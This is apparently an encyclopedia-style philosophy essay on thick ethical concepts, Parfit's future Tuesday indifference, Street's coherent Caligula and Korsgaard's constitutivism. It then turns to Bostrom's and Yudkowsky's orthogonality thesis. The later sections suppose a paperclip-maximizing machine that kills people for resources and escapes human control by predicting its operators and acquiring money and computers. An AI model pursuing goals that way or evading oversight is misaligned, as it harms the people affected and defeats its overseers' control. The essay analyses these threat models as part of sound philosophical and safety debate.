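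Putnam's third argument is about thick words. A parent who says that her son's teacher is very cruel doesn't need to add that he is not a good teacher. A historian can use the same word to explain events, as when she writes that a ruler's cruelties provoked several rebellions. Putnam argues that if "cruel" were a description with an attitude attached, we should be able to state the description by itself. Hare had suggested that the description was something like "causing deep suffering". But surgeons who operated before anaesthetics caused terrible pain and were not normally cruel. Someone who debauches a gifted young person to ruin her talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. Putnam adds that "suffering" already carries an evaluation, since it doesn't just mean pain. He concludes that nobody can state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using "cruel"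 or a synonym.

If he is right, the metaphysical version of the distinction faces a problem. "The emperor was cruel" seems to be a plain truth about the past, and if it is also irreducibly an evaluation, there is at least one value fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* adds that this would make it easier to defend the claim that values cause things to happen, which would help realists such as Boyd.

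Williams accepted that "the emperor was cruel" could be true but denied that it could be true independently of every perspective. He thought a finished physics would describe the world as it is apart from any perspective, and would not mention cruelty. Putnam replied that it would not mention the colour green either, although shopkeepers and farmers have practical reasons to care about what is green. Cruelty is therefore no more suspect than green for being left out of physics. But Putnam's reply also allows that a mind without human interests could leave cruelty out of its physics without making that physics worse.

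### Splitting "cruel" into a description and an attitude

Hare thought the descriptive part of a word like "cruel" could always be separated from the evaluative part. English may have no neutral word for what cruel people do, but a speaker can make one by saying "cruel" in a special tone or putting it in quotation marks. He also imagined a person who does not value kindness but recognises the qualities that other people call kind, and can predict whether they will call a new person kind. Someone unmoved by cruelty could presumably predict what others will call cruel.

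Blomberg replies that Hare has misunderstood the thought experiment. McDowell already allows that a person can predict without sharing the attitude, and Hare assumes that the qualities the hard-bitten person recognises are purely descriptive. McDowell's side says that an outsider must grasp the point of "cruel" in imagination, which is supposed to take more than learning a neutral equivalent but less than accepting the evaluation. Blomberg also thinks they have not made clear what this grasp involves.

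Simon Blackburn, a contemporary expressivist, also separates description from attitude, but unlike Hare, he doesn't treat both as parts of the word's meaning. A speaker who says "fat" with a sneer expresses contempt, but the contempt isn't part of what "fat" means. Blackburn thinks that "cruel" corresponds to a describable kind of behaviour. He accepts that some other words, such as "funny", are shapeless, but he sees no threat to expressivism in this, because people's reactions need not all track one natural feature. Funny things may have nothing in common except that we find them funny.

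Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka separate description from evaluation in a subtler way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their analysis of "just", and a parallel analysis of "cruel" would say roughly that an act is cruel if it is bad because of some feature of how the agent treats another creature's suffering or loss. The word does not specify which feature, so a person has to judge which ways of treating others are bad to find out, and the anthropologist is in no position to do that. She would therefore fail, as McDowell says, even though "cruel" divides into a partial description and the thin concept "bad". This is probably the best reply to Putnam, because it accepts what is plausible in the thought experiment and still separates description from evaluation.

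### Millgram's search for the argument

Elijah Millgram is unsympathetic to the fact-value distinction and doubted that Hume's arguments could support the is-ought gap today. But in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction* (1995), he holds that thick concepts give no reason to reject the distinction. He looked for an argument to the contrary in Williams, McDowell, Putnam and Murdoch, and concluded that none of them had made one.

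He writes a star after a thick word to mark Hare's neutral version, so "cruel\*" applies to whatever "cruel" does but condemns nothing. Critics of the distinction have to say what is wrong with cruel\*. Pointing out that we got it from "cruel" isn't enough, because people can learn a word without thinking about its source. Programmers took "debugging" from a word for insects, but a beginner can learn to debug a program without thinking about insects. Nor does it matter much that nobody can define cruel\* in other words. People usually coin a word because the existing ones won't do, so most words resist such definitions, whether or not they evaluate anything.

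Millgram argues that even if only people with a certain evaluative outlook can tell which acts are cruel, the word's description and evaluation can still be distinct. Nobody without a liver can discern any facts, since a person without one would be dead, but that doesn't make facts and livers hard to tell apart. The comparison may seem unfair, because people don't consult their livers when they decide whether an act was cruel, and they may well consult their disapproval. Millgram replies that if disapproval helps to decide what the word applies to, then the word has two sets of criteria, just as "delicious" might mean food of a certain kind that the speaker likes, and the evaluation is still distinct from the description.

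McDowell also argued that no set of rules could reproduce everything a virtuous person would do. Millgram accepts this for an ideal concept whose correct use guarantees right action. But nobody seems to possess such a concept, and ordinary speakers who use "cruel" correctly still do cruel things. Millgram sympathizes instead with Murdoch's complaint that the fact-value distinction comes from a false picture of the mind, in which an isolated will chooses values. That dispute is about moral psychology, and examining the word "cruel" could not settle it.

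### A machine that predicts what people call cruel

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) treats thick concepts, such as cruelty, as an obstacle for machine ethics, because spelling them out seems to require separating the description from the evaluation. This is a serious problem for a programmer who has to write a definition of "cruel", but less serious for one who trains a system on examples to predict whether people would call an act cruel. Blomberg reports that in 1998 the particularist Jonathan Dancy used connectionist models, networks that learn from cases, to argue that a physical system could master a shapeless concept.

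Would such a system grasp the point of the word? If Blackburn is right that "cruel" has a descriptive shape, it might not need to. If McDowell is right, it would. To get the surgeon and the ruined talent right, it would have to take account of what people mind, what the agent intended and what would count as an excuse. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue from a general theory of meaning that language models already have a conceptual grasp of morality. Suppose that they and McDowell are both right. It still does not follow that the system cares:

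1. Predicting perfectly what people call cruel requires grasping the point of the word.
2. Grasping the point requires being able to take up, at least in imagination, the outlook of people who object to cruelty.
3. It is possible to take up an outlook in imagination without holding it.

So nothing in perfect prediction requires the system to object to cruelty.

The critics of the dichotomy argue for the first two premises and largely accept the third. Williams's observer need not share the values she studies, and Putnam says that someone may know an act is cruel and not be motivated to refrain from it. A bully who knows exactly which remark about a classmate's dead mother will hurt most may understand cruelty better than a kind but clumsy friend does. A machine could likewise use its understanding to spare people or to hurt them. Designers who want to give AI "thick" models of human values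 would still have to make sure those models governed its behavior.

A follower of McDowell would say that the bully's understanding is incomplete. McDowell allows, in a passage that Millgram quotes, that someone may perceive what a virtuous person would and fail to act on it, but only because a contrary desire has left his appreciation of it "clouded, or unfocused". On this view, the bully's desire to impress his friends keeps him from fully appreciating what he is doing. But a machine might be indifferent without having any contrary desire. McDowell's follower would then have to say that the machine never had the full appreciation, even though it could apply the word perfectly. That may be true, but skill at prediction need not supply the missing appreciation, as in the case of the bereaved colleague.

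Putnam makes the stronger claim that nobody could acquire a thick ethical concept without sharing the relevant point of view at some time. If that held for machines, any system that had mastered "cruel" would once have minded cruelty. The claim is plausible for children, who learn the word from adults who scold and comfort them, but a network learns very differently, from millions of written examples. Even people can keep the concept after they lose the concern. An executioner who felt sick at his first flogging may feel nothing at his hundredth and still know that it is cruel.

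McDowell's follower has a better reply, that people can be wrong about what is cruel. Many Elizabethans enjoyed bear-baiting and saw no cruelty in it, and a perfect predictor of their verdicts would have repeated their mistake. Putnam agrees with Murdoch that one can always understand cruelty better, and perhaps only someone who cares about bears would reconsider whether baiting them is cruel. The system could instead try to predict what people would say after more experience and thought. If that question has a definite answer, finding it is still prediction. If it has no answer until someone cares enough to reconsider the case, an indifferent machine would have to wait for that person. The machine would lack a kind of moral insight, but it could be as good as ever at pursuing goals unrelated to bears.

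## Indifference to future Tuesdays: can a final goal be irrational?

On Hume's view, a desire can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or a bad choice of means, so a machine that understood cruelty perfectly and didn't mind it would have made no mistake. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought a desire could also be irrational because of what it is for, even in someone who knows every relevant fact and plans perfectly. His best-known example concerns a man's attitude to his own pain. If even that attitude can't be irrational, it is hard to see how indifference to other people's pain could be.

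### The man who does not mind future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a man who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. If he needs an operation, he will choose an agonizing one next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

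Parfit rules out everything that might excuse the choice. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more and that he will be the one to feel it. He knows that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar, and he has no other belief that would justify treating it differently. He also makes no error about means, since booking the surgeon for Tuesday is the right way to get what he wants. Parfit still thinks the man is irrational, since he prefers the worse pain only because it will fall on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it. By "irrational" Parfit means only "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree.

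Parfit thinks Hume was wrong to suppose that reasoning concerns only beliefs. People also have reasons for acting, and a person's reason for doing something is seldom that he wants to do it. He helps a stranger because she needs help, or reads a book because it is witty. Features like these make an act worth doing. A desire can therefore go wrong by aiming at something that has no such features, or that is worth avoiding.

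A Humean could answer that wit is a reason to read a book only for people who care about wit. Parfit accepts that many reasons depend on desires. He says he would have no reason to read a book on the causes of the First World War if he didn't want to know what they were. So the dispute is about whether the reason to avoid agony also depends on a desire.

Parfit doesn't consider a desire irrational just because it is odd. He loves cold showers and other people hate them, and he thinks neither attitude is irrational. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon, which Parfit calls "an excellent whim". Even choosing the worse of two pains can make sense for someone who is doing penance or wants to toughen himself.

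Parfit is much less tolerant of arbitrary lines. He imagines a man who cares equally about every part of the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven months, because the longer ordeal is more than a year away. Another man gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home, but not to those who live a mile and a quarter away. Parfit thinks both men are irrational, because pain is just as bad on one side of the line as on the other.

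But he also says that someone who has no concern for others at all, though deplorable, "may not be irrational". The man who cares only about people up to a mile away can be accused of drawing an arbitrary line, but someone who cares about nobody can't. A machine equally indifferent to all suffering would draw no such line either.

### Consistent indifference to agony

A Humean can therefore accept Parfit's verdict but reject his explanation of it, as Chappell describes in *Parfit's Ethics*. Perhaps rationality requires us to treat like cases alike, as Michael Smith thought when he required desires to be suitably general. The man's fault would then be to combine indifference to Tuesday's pain with concern about Wednesday's, and indifference to a pain would not be a fault in itself.

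If that were his only fault, he could correct it by ceasing to care about future agony on any day of the week. Chappell objects that this would make his error worse. In 2011 Parfit put forward an argument that doesn't depend on arbitrary lines, which Chappell calls the Agony Argument. In outline:

1. Everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, whatever they now want.
2. If all reasons came from present desires, a person who did not care about future agony would have no reason to avoid it.
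3. So not all reasons come from present desires.

David Sobel, who defends the view that reasons come from desires, answered that the desires need not be present ones. He suggested that if a person will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help himself get it. On Tuesday the man will desperately want the pain to stop, so on Monday he has a reason to choose the milder operation.

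This accounts for the man's reasons for action, but Chappell points out that it gives weight to future desires regardless of what they are for. If on Tuesday the man were going to want to feel agony, without enjoying it at all, or to count blades of grass, that desire would give him as strong a reason as an equally strong desire to avoid agony. Some defenders of desire-based reasons would accept this. Many other people will think that wanting to avoid agony is warranted in a way that wanting to feel it is not, and if they are right, reasons do not come only from desires.

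Parfit's argument may also apply more widely than his remark about people who care for nobody suggests. The natural explanation of why Tuesday's pain matters is that it will feel just as bad as Wednesday's. But as Chappell notes, pain also feels just as bad when it is somebody else's. A prudent egoist might reply that he won't feel the stranger's pain. Parfit would answer that a particular person makes each choice at a particular time. If the egoist may ask why he should make a sacrifice for other people, he may equally ask why he should make one now for the person he will be next year. Parfit thought that a theory which dismisses only one of these questions is unstable. This is a strong objection to egoism, but the egoist can avoid it by becoming indifferent to his own future too. Only the claim that agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it rules out this response.

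### Street's defence of Tuesday indifference

Sharon Street, whom Williamson was answering with his example of the leopard and impala, denies that anything gives everyone a reason regardless of what they value. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her definition, which is roughly that a fact is a reason for someone to act if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. For example, a woman who thinks an insult is a reason for revenge may find that this judgment doesn't survive comparison with her other beliefs about how to live. If it does survive, she has a reason for revenge.

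This view implies that people with very strange but coherent values would have very strange reasons. Street calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics. She argues in her 2009 article "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" that they seem irrational mainly because philosophers describe them in a sentence or two, and that they seem less irrational when we imagine their lives in full.

As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts, she distinguishes two ways of filling in Parfit's story. In Parfit's version, the man begins to care about his pain at midnight on Monday. He would then try to cancel the operation, so on Monday he has to make sure he can't, perhaps by paying someone to lock him in the hospital. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body every Tuesday, so the man who books the surgeon starts to look ruthless towards somebody else rather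 than confused about his own good.

In the other version, he does not mind pain when Tuesday comes either. Street calls this character Indy and supposes that some odd evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he feels pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Choosing the Tuesday operation is then about as sensible as choosing to be sedated for it.

In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Richard Chappell objects that Indy isn't the man Parfit had in mind. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. So his preference may depend on what the pain is like, not on the day. Chappell separates the two by giving Indy a choice. A machine can give him intense suffering on a Tuesday, after convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he can't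 detach himself, or moderate suffering on an actual Wednesday. Choosing the moderate suffering would be sane, but it would mean that he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he is indifferent to it, but he no longer seems reasonable.

This shows that Indy's life is no defence of the man in Parfit's example. It doesn't show that the man is irrational, since Chappell relies there on the same intuition as Parfit. Street could say that the intuition comes from our own values, which don't include an exemption for Tuesdays. And because a Humean can blame the man's arbitrary line, an agent with terrible goals that involve no such line would be a clearer test of whether a goal can be wrong in itself.

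### The ideally coherent Caligula

Street discusses such an agent, whom she takes from the American philosopher Allan Gibbard and who is named after Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty. This ideally coherent Caligula aims to make other people suffer, and nothing else he values counts against this. He has no false beliefs about his victims, no wish for their affection and no hidden shame. No actual tyrant is likely to be so consistent, and the real Caligula probably had values that his cruelty violated. But Street accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula is possible, and that he would have good reason to torture people.

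She can accept this and still condemn him. Her own values give her reason to protect his victims and to lock him up. She also suggests separating what is *morally* right from what a person has most reason to do overall. He may be as immoral as anyone could be, but she denies that his immorality must give him a reason to stop.

Realists agree that such a person is possible, but they say he is mistaken about what is worth doing. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that realism is more plausible because only realism supports the conviction that torturing people for fun is wrong always and everywhere. This argument is less decisive than it sounds, because Street can also believe that what Caligula does is terrible, and most people are far surer of that than they are that Caligula himself has a reason to stop.

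Street also objects to realism. Besides Caligula, there could be an eccentric who devotes his life to counting blades of grass, another who devotes his to clasping his hands, and countless others, all with coherent values. If realism is true, nearly all of them are wrong. A realist who is confident that people like us are the ones who see the truth is like someone who insists she has won the lottery before hearing the numbers.

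The realist answers that the comparison assumes every outlook is equally likely to be correct, like tickets in a lottery. Someone who thinks agony really is bad has no reason to give "agony is bad" and "agony is good" the same odds. Street will reply that this takes for granted the judgments she is questioning. It does, but someone who set aside all her judgments about what matters would have nothing left to base the odds on, so some circularity seems unavoidable. Caligula, however, could give the same answer just as confidently. If realism is true, the realist would be right and Caligula wrong, but she might still have no argument that ought to move him.

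### Korsgaard's argument from agency

Followers of Kant have a more ambitious response to Caligula, which is that he couldn't exist. The best-known version is Christine Korsgaard's in *The Sources of Normativity*. She tries to show that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to moral principles, whatever else he wants. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A reflective being can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To act, she needs a reason.
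2. She finds reasons in her conception of who she is, for instance as a nurse, a mother or a friend.
3. She could give up any one of these roles, but not all of them, because then she would have no reasons left. She needs some such role because she is a being who acts for reasons, and Korsgaard calls this aspect of her "humanity".
4. So in treating any role as a source of reasons, she treats her own humanity as valuable.
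5. Other people have the same humanity, so she must value it in them as well.

If this is right, Caligula's values only look coherent, because valuing anything commits him to valuing the humanity of the people he tortures.

The last step is the hardest to defend. Caligula may say that he values his own humanity because it is his. Korsgaard answers that reasons are essentially public, so nobody can treat something as a reason for himself while denying it any force for others. But people seem to do this all the time, as when two chess players each try to win. Baker (2016) concludes in *Contingency in Korsgaard's Metaethics* that her argument works against some moral sceptics but not all, because some people can value things without incurring moral obligations in the way she describes. Her argument also doesn't work against somebody who values nothing.

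David Enoch raised a different objection, which would apply even if every step were sound. His target is constitutivism, the project of deriving norms from what it is to be an agent, which includes Smith's recent attempt to rank agents as we might rank parasites. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) imagines someone who accepts that agents have the commitments Korsgaard describes, but says he is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without those commitments. Similarly, a chess player who leaves his king in check may say that he is playing shmess, which is just like chess except that it allows this, and we then have to give him a reason to play chess instead. Enoch argues that agency can't be the source of all reasons, because we need a reason to be agents in the first place.

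Some constitutivists answer that agency is inescapable, unlike chess, since anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating as agents do. But inescapability isn't enough by itself. A prisoner forced to play chess can't escape the game, but he may have no reason to try to win.

In *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2018) gives a better reply, which is that constitutivists don't need to supply a reason to be an agent. The nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody has a further reason to be an agent. Similarly, a man who became a father by accident, and had no reason to become one, may still have excellent reasons to feed his child. Matthew Silverstein also argues, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), that philosophers have greatly overestimated the force of Enoch's objection. Paakkunainen's reply removes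 Enoch's demand, but constitutivists still have to show that moral norms follow from agency, and the fifth step of Korsgaard's argument does not show this.

### Would the argument bind an artificial planner?

Suppose engineers build a program that is excellent at planning. It predicts the results of each available action, scores them against a fixed goal and takes the action with the highest score. Korsgaard's argument starts from a being that steps back from its impulses and asks whether to endorse them. The planner never does this with its goal, so the argument does not apply to it. The planner also settles what to do without any beliefs about what it ought to do, which fits Clarke-Doane's suggestion that people may not need knowledge of norms to settle what to do.

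A constitutivist could say that the planner is therefore not an agent and doesn't really act. That may be a reasonable use of the word "act", but a program that diverts a city's water supply does the same harm to the inhabitants whether or not the diversion counts as an action. A machine could in practice be something like Enoch's shmagent, though it may be odd for a human being to claim to be one.

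A more sophisticated planner might examine its goal and consider changing it. It would need some standard for deciding, and the obvious one is the goal it already has. By that standard, its ability to reason is valuable as a means to the goal. But Korsgaard's fourth step requires the planner to value its own rational nature as the source of its reasons. Unless it does, nothing commits it to valuing anyone else's.

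Even if the argument did apply, it would show only that an indifferent planner was inconsistent. A good planner would have a motive to remove some inconsistencies. Parfit gives the example of preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Someone with these preferences might pay a small fee for each exchange and end up with what he started with. But the indifferent planner need not lose anything it wants by valuing its own rational nature and ignoring everyone else's, so becoming better at planning would give it no motive to remove that inconsistency.

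### Mistaken goals and goals that others reject

Parfit thinks some final goals are mistaken. A person who seeks agony for its own sake is seeking something worth avoiding, however strongly he wants it. He may still be reasoning well from what he believes. Parfit (2001) distinguishes what people have reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for them to do, which depends on their beliefs. A guest who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire may rationally jump into the canal, although he has no reason to. Similarly, an agent could have an unjustified goal without being irrational, because it didn't know what the goal was like.

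The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays has no such excuse, since he knows all the facts. Parfit considers the claim that nobody who knew the facts and thought clearly would have an irrational desire. He replies that this is either true by definition, if "thinking clearly" includes not having such desires, or a factual claim whose truth is hard to predict. So his view that some goals are unjustified doesn't imply that an intelligent agent couldn't have them, and Bostrom could later use the example in his argument about machines without first refuting Parfit.

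Street holds that a goal can be criticized only from within the agent's own values. Most people can still be criticized on these terms, because their values conflict in ways they have not noticed. A man who neglects his children for his career may discover that he has been acting against nearly everything he cares about. An ideally coherent Caligula would have no such conflict to discover. Other people could have excellent reasons to oppose him, but those would not be reasons for him.

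On Street's view, final goals are unjustified in the strong sense that no reasons favour one over another regardless of what anybody values. This doesn't make all goals equally good, because a person has to judge them from some standpoint, and some goals are better than others to anyone who values anything. Suppose a machine's final goal was to count blades of grass, and it had no conflicting values. Parfit could say that the goal wasn't worth pursuing. Street would say that the machine had reason to go on counting, and that people who needed the field for something else had reason to stop it.

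## The paperclip maximizer: how Bostrom and Yudkowsky use Hume

The paperclip maximizer, like the machine that counts blades of grass, is an imaginary machine with a strange goal. Its only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces it to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and calls it a stock example of an agent with "arbitrary and potentially dangerous final goals". The machine would have a reason to harm people even though it has nothing against them, because their bodies contain atoms it could use for paperclips and they might try to switch it off.

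Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, argue that an AI clever enough to take over the world's industry would not necessarily decide that paperclips aren't worth the trouble. Many people find the example absurd because they think it would. Bostrom mentions Hume's theory of motivation and Yudkowsky mentions Hume's paragraph on "is" and "ought", but neither needs Hume as much as people often suppose.

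### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) asks us to imagine a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Each point represents an agent with a particular level of intelligence and a particular final goal. According to his orthogonality thesis, nearly all of these agents could in principle exist, including an extremely intelligent one that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

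Bostrom thinks the paperclip maximizer seems odd because people are used to a narrow range of minds. The brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill were nearly identical compared with all possible minds, though the two seem very different to us. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

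Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The thesis is plausible largely because of this definition. If being intelligent included caring about worthwhile things, a brilliant paperclip maximizer would be impossible by definition. But a machine that could outwit its operators could be just as dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent, and Bostrom chose the narrower sense because he wanted to know what such machines would do.

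Müller and Cannon object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the usual argument that AI is dangerous uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, but they think a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and a generally intelligent machine might be able to question its goals. However, escaping control seems to require mainly instrumental skills, such as predicting what the operators will do and getting money and computers, and a machine could have these skills without ever questioning its goals.

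The phrase "more or less any" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a system may count as having a goal only if the goal is connected to its decisions. A machine that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up each time it needs it.

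Making paperclips is not an exception of this kind. But Bostrom claims only that a brilliant machine with this goal is logically possible, not that it would be easy to build or is likely to exist.

### Where Hume enters Bostrom's argument

Bostrom mentions Hume in answer to one objection, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire true moral beliefs.
2. Such beliefs necessarily motivate anyone who has them.
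3. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would be motivated to act morally, and could not have just any final goal.

The Humean theory of motivation rules out the second premise, because it holds that beliefs never motivate without a desire. This reply does not rely on Hume's paragraph on "is" and "ought".

The Humean theory does not prove the thesis either. Even if no belief can produce a desire, it might be impossible to build an intelligent agent without giving it some concern for others. The theory rules out only one way intelligence might lead to good goals, so Bostrom needs other grounds for ruling out the rest.

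He also says that the thesis doesn't presuppose the Humean theory, and describes three ways the thesis could be true even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves.

**Stronger desires.** A man may believe that he ought to visit his mother in hospital, feel some pull to go, and stay at the poker table because his desire to keep playing is stronger. Similarly, a machine's moral beliefs might motivate it to spare people while a much stronger desire for paperclips prevailed. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) objects that if moral beliefs motivate at all, they should motivate very strongly, since a moral belief gives a decisive reason to act. But people often fail to do what they think they have decisive reason to do. A better objection is that this machine would not be a pure paperclip maximizer, because it might spare people whenever doing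 so meant making only slightly fewer paperclips.

**Missing beliefs.** A machine might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Philosophical Disquisitions doubts this, because skill at means-ends reasoning must include a capacity for accurate beliefs. But the machine needs accurate beliefs only about things that bear on its plans. To predict what a town will do, it has to know that the inhabitants think their lives matter, but it doesn't obviously have to agree. This is the most promising of the three, because it is compatible with any view of how strongly moral beliefs motivate.

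It might be possible to build a powerful system that has nothing like human beliefs and desires, and to make it pursue any goal. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that this little more than restates the thesis. The objection is fair because Bostrom gives no example of such a system, though Armstrong later tried to describe some.

Bostrom uses Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays to separate intelligence from rationality. He takes no position on whether the man is irrational, because such a man could still be excellent at planning. Philosophical Disquisitions calls this distinction "a dubious definitional game" and suggests that anyone really good at planning could not stay indifferent in this way. But Parfit stipulated that the man makes no error about means. Bostrom treats objective moral facts the same way. Even if every fully rational agent would understand and act on them,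 a superb planner might lack some faculty that full rationality requires.

### Yudkowsky's "better than" ordering

Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article he wrote for the website Arbital, starts from Hume's paragraph on "is" and "ought". He suggests that every claim about what is better, good or prudent mentions an ordering of actions or outcomes, which he calls V. "It's better to go outside than to stay inside" then becomes:

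staying inside <<sub>V</sub> going outside

"It is sunny outside" doesn't contain V. Whether it's better to go out may depend on the weather, but we can check the weather without first deciding what is better.

Yudkowsky takes only that last observation from Hume. He needs the premise that we can answer many questions of fact by observing and by considering other facts, without consulting V. He explicitly leaves open whether we can derive claims about V from facts, so he doesn't need the is-ought gap that Prior and Searle attacked.

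Suppose a company asks a computer to compare three policies for a paperclip factory. The computer predicts how many paperclips each policy would produce and how many people would die. Two programs then score the policies using these predictions. One gives a policy one point per million paperclips. The other does the same but subtracts 100 points for every death, which is a crude way to include concern for people but is enough for this example.

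| Policy | Paperclips (millions) | Deaths | Maximizer's score | Humane score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Run the factory as it is | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Remove the safety guards | 12 | 3 | 12 | −288 |
| Take the steel from the town's bridge | 50 | 40 | 50 | −3,950 |

The two programs agree on every prediction, but the maximizer takes the steel and the humane program leaves the factory as it is. If an engineer discovers that most of the bridge is too rusty to use and the rest would yield only 8 million paperclips, both programs should accept the correction. The maximizer will then remove the safety guards instead. The correction changes its plan but gives it no reason to score deaths differently.

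The maximizer can't ignore the deaths either. Forty deaths would probably bring the police, who might close the factory, so the maximizer needs to predict deaths as accurately as the humane program does.

### A machine built out of factual questions

It is natural to think of the maximizer as having its own version of V, on which more paperclips are better. Yudkowsky thinks this picture is useful but misleading. He prefers to describe the machine as built entirely out of factual questions, such as how many paperclips a policy π would produce and which policy would produce a large number. In symbols, it carries out

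π\* = argmax<sub>π</sub> E[paperclips | π]

where E[paperclips | π] is the number of paperclips it expects if it follows π, and "argmax" picks out the policy for which that number is highest. Both steps are calculations, and neither requires a judgment that paperclips are good. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes an earlier remark of Yudkowsky's that, once the factual question can be answered, such an agent "is constructed by hooking up that answer to motor output".

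No machine has time to investigate everything. People choose what to study partly out of curiosity, so one might expect a machine interested only in paperclips to neglect physics. Yudkowsky answers that if studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, a competent maximizer could work this out as well as we can, and would study electromagnetism for that reason.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This describes animals well, but a maximizer's learning would also depend on its goal, and would favour metallurgy over poetry. An agent's goal can shape what it learns even if its intelligence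 doesn't determine that goal. The objection is stronger against predictions about the machines people will actually build, if those machines acquire their abilities and values together.

### Why the maximizer is no argument for relativism

Suppose the machine is about to dismantle somebody for his atoms. If we picture it as having a rival version of V, it seems to disagree with him about the value of his life. He might then wonder why such an intelligent being isn't convinced that his values are better justified, and conclude that they aren't.

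Yudkowsky denies that there is any such disagreement. The machine has correctly calculated that dismantling the man will lead to more paperclips, but it hasn't considered what his life is worth. Nor does it judge its own ordering to be better justified than V. If it rewrites its own program, it calculates how many paperclips the new version would make, not whether that version is justified. We can learn from it which programs produce paperclips, but not what is right. Because the maximizer isn't arguing with us, its intelligence gives us no reason to doubt our own position, as losing an argument to a brilliant opponent might.

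This is a good answer to anyone who treats the machine's indifference as evidence against objective values, but it doesn't show that such values exist. If Mackie was right that nothing is objectively better than anything else, the maximizer would behave the same way.

"Orthogonality", an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point with a machine that wants tiny titanium cubes. The machine could "ace a written exam on ethics", because it could calculate which action was best, but its actions would depend on a different calculation. The supplement also includes a conversation between two intelligent birds whose species thinks it correct to have a prime number of stones in a nest. One asks whether that makes their nests arbitrary. The other replies that it depends on what "arbitrary" means. It says it can't change its tastes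 on a whim, any more than it can decide to prefer chocolate bird seed to vanilla, but no amount of logic would make an alien share them.

The second bird goes further than the Arbital article by saying that there is no cosmic measuring stick for humour and that the standard is inside the birds. Applied to morality, this is close to Street's view, and Parfit would reject it. The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on this claim, since a realist can accept the thesis and still call the machine's goal bad.

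### Weak and strong forms

It is one thing for a brilliant paperclip maximizer to be possible and another for it to be as capable as a brilliant machine with better goals. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes two forms of the thesis:

- **Weak:** since people or machines could work out how to make paperclips, somewhere among all possible designs there is an agent that pursues paperclips for their own sake.
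- **Strong:** such an agent need not be more complicated, less efficient or less able to reflect on itself than an agent with some other goal. The only special difficulty is whatever difficulty there is in making paperclips.

Yudkowsky tests the strong form of the orthogonality thesis by imagining aliens who offer us a fortune for every paperclip. We would have no special trouble planning how to make them, and we would still remember to eat and would do scientific research if it helped. The strong form implies that a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well as we would. It would be false if, for example, the machine could keep its goal only because it was not intelligent enough to notice that paperclips were pointless.

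The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that an agent can achieve every goal. No agent could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, no matter how much the aliens paid.

One argument for the thesis is that there are an enormous number of possible minds. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* considers the objection that this proves too much, since some of those minds should also believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Perhaps some do, but we would expect them to be bad at arithmetic and at anything that depends on it. The number of possible minds therefore gives little support to the strong form of the thesis. The better reply to the objection is that a false belief about arithmetic would spoil a machine's predictions, whereas a different goal would not, as in the table of factory policies.

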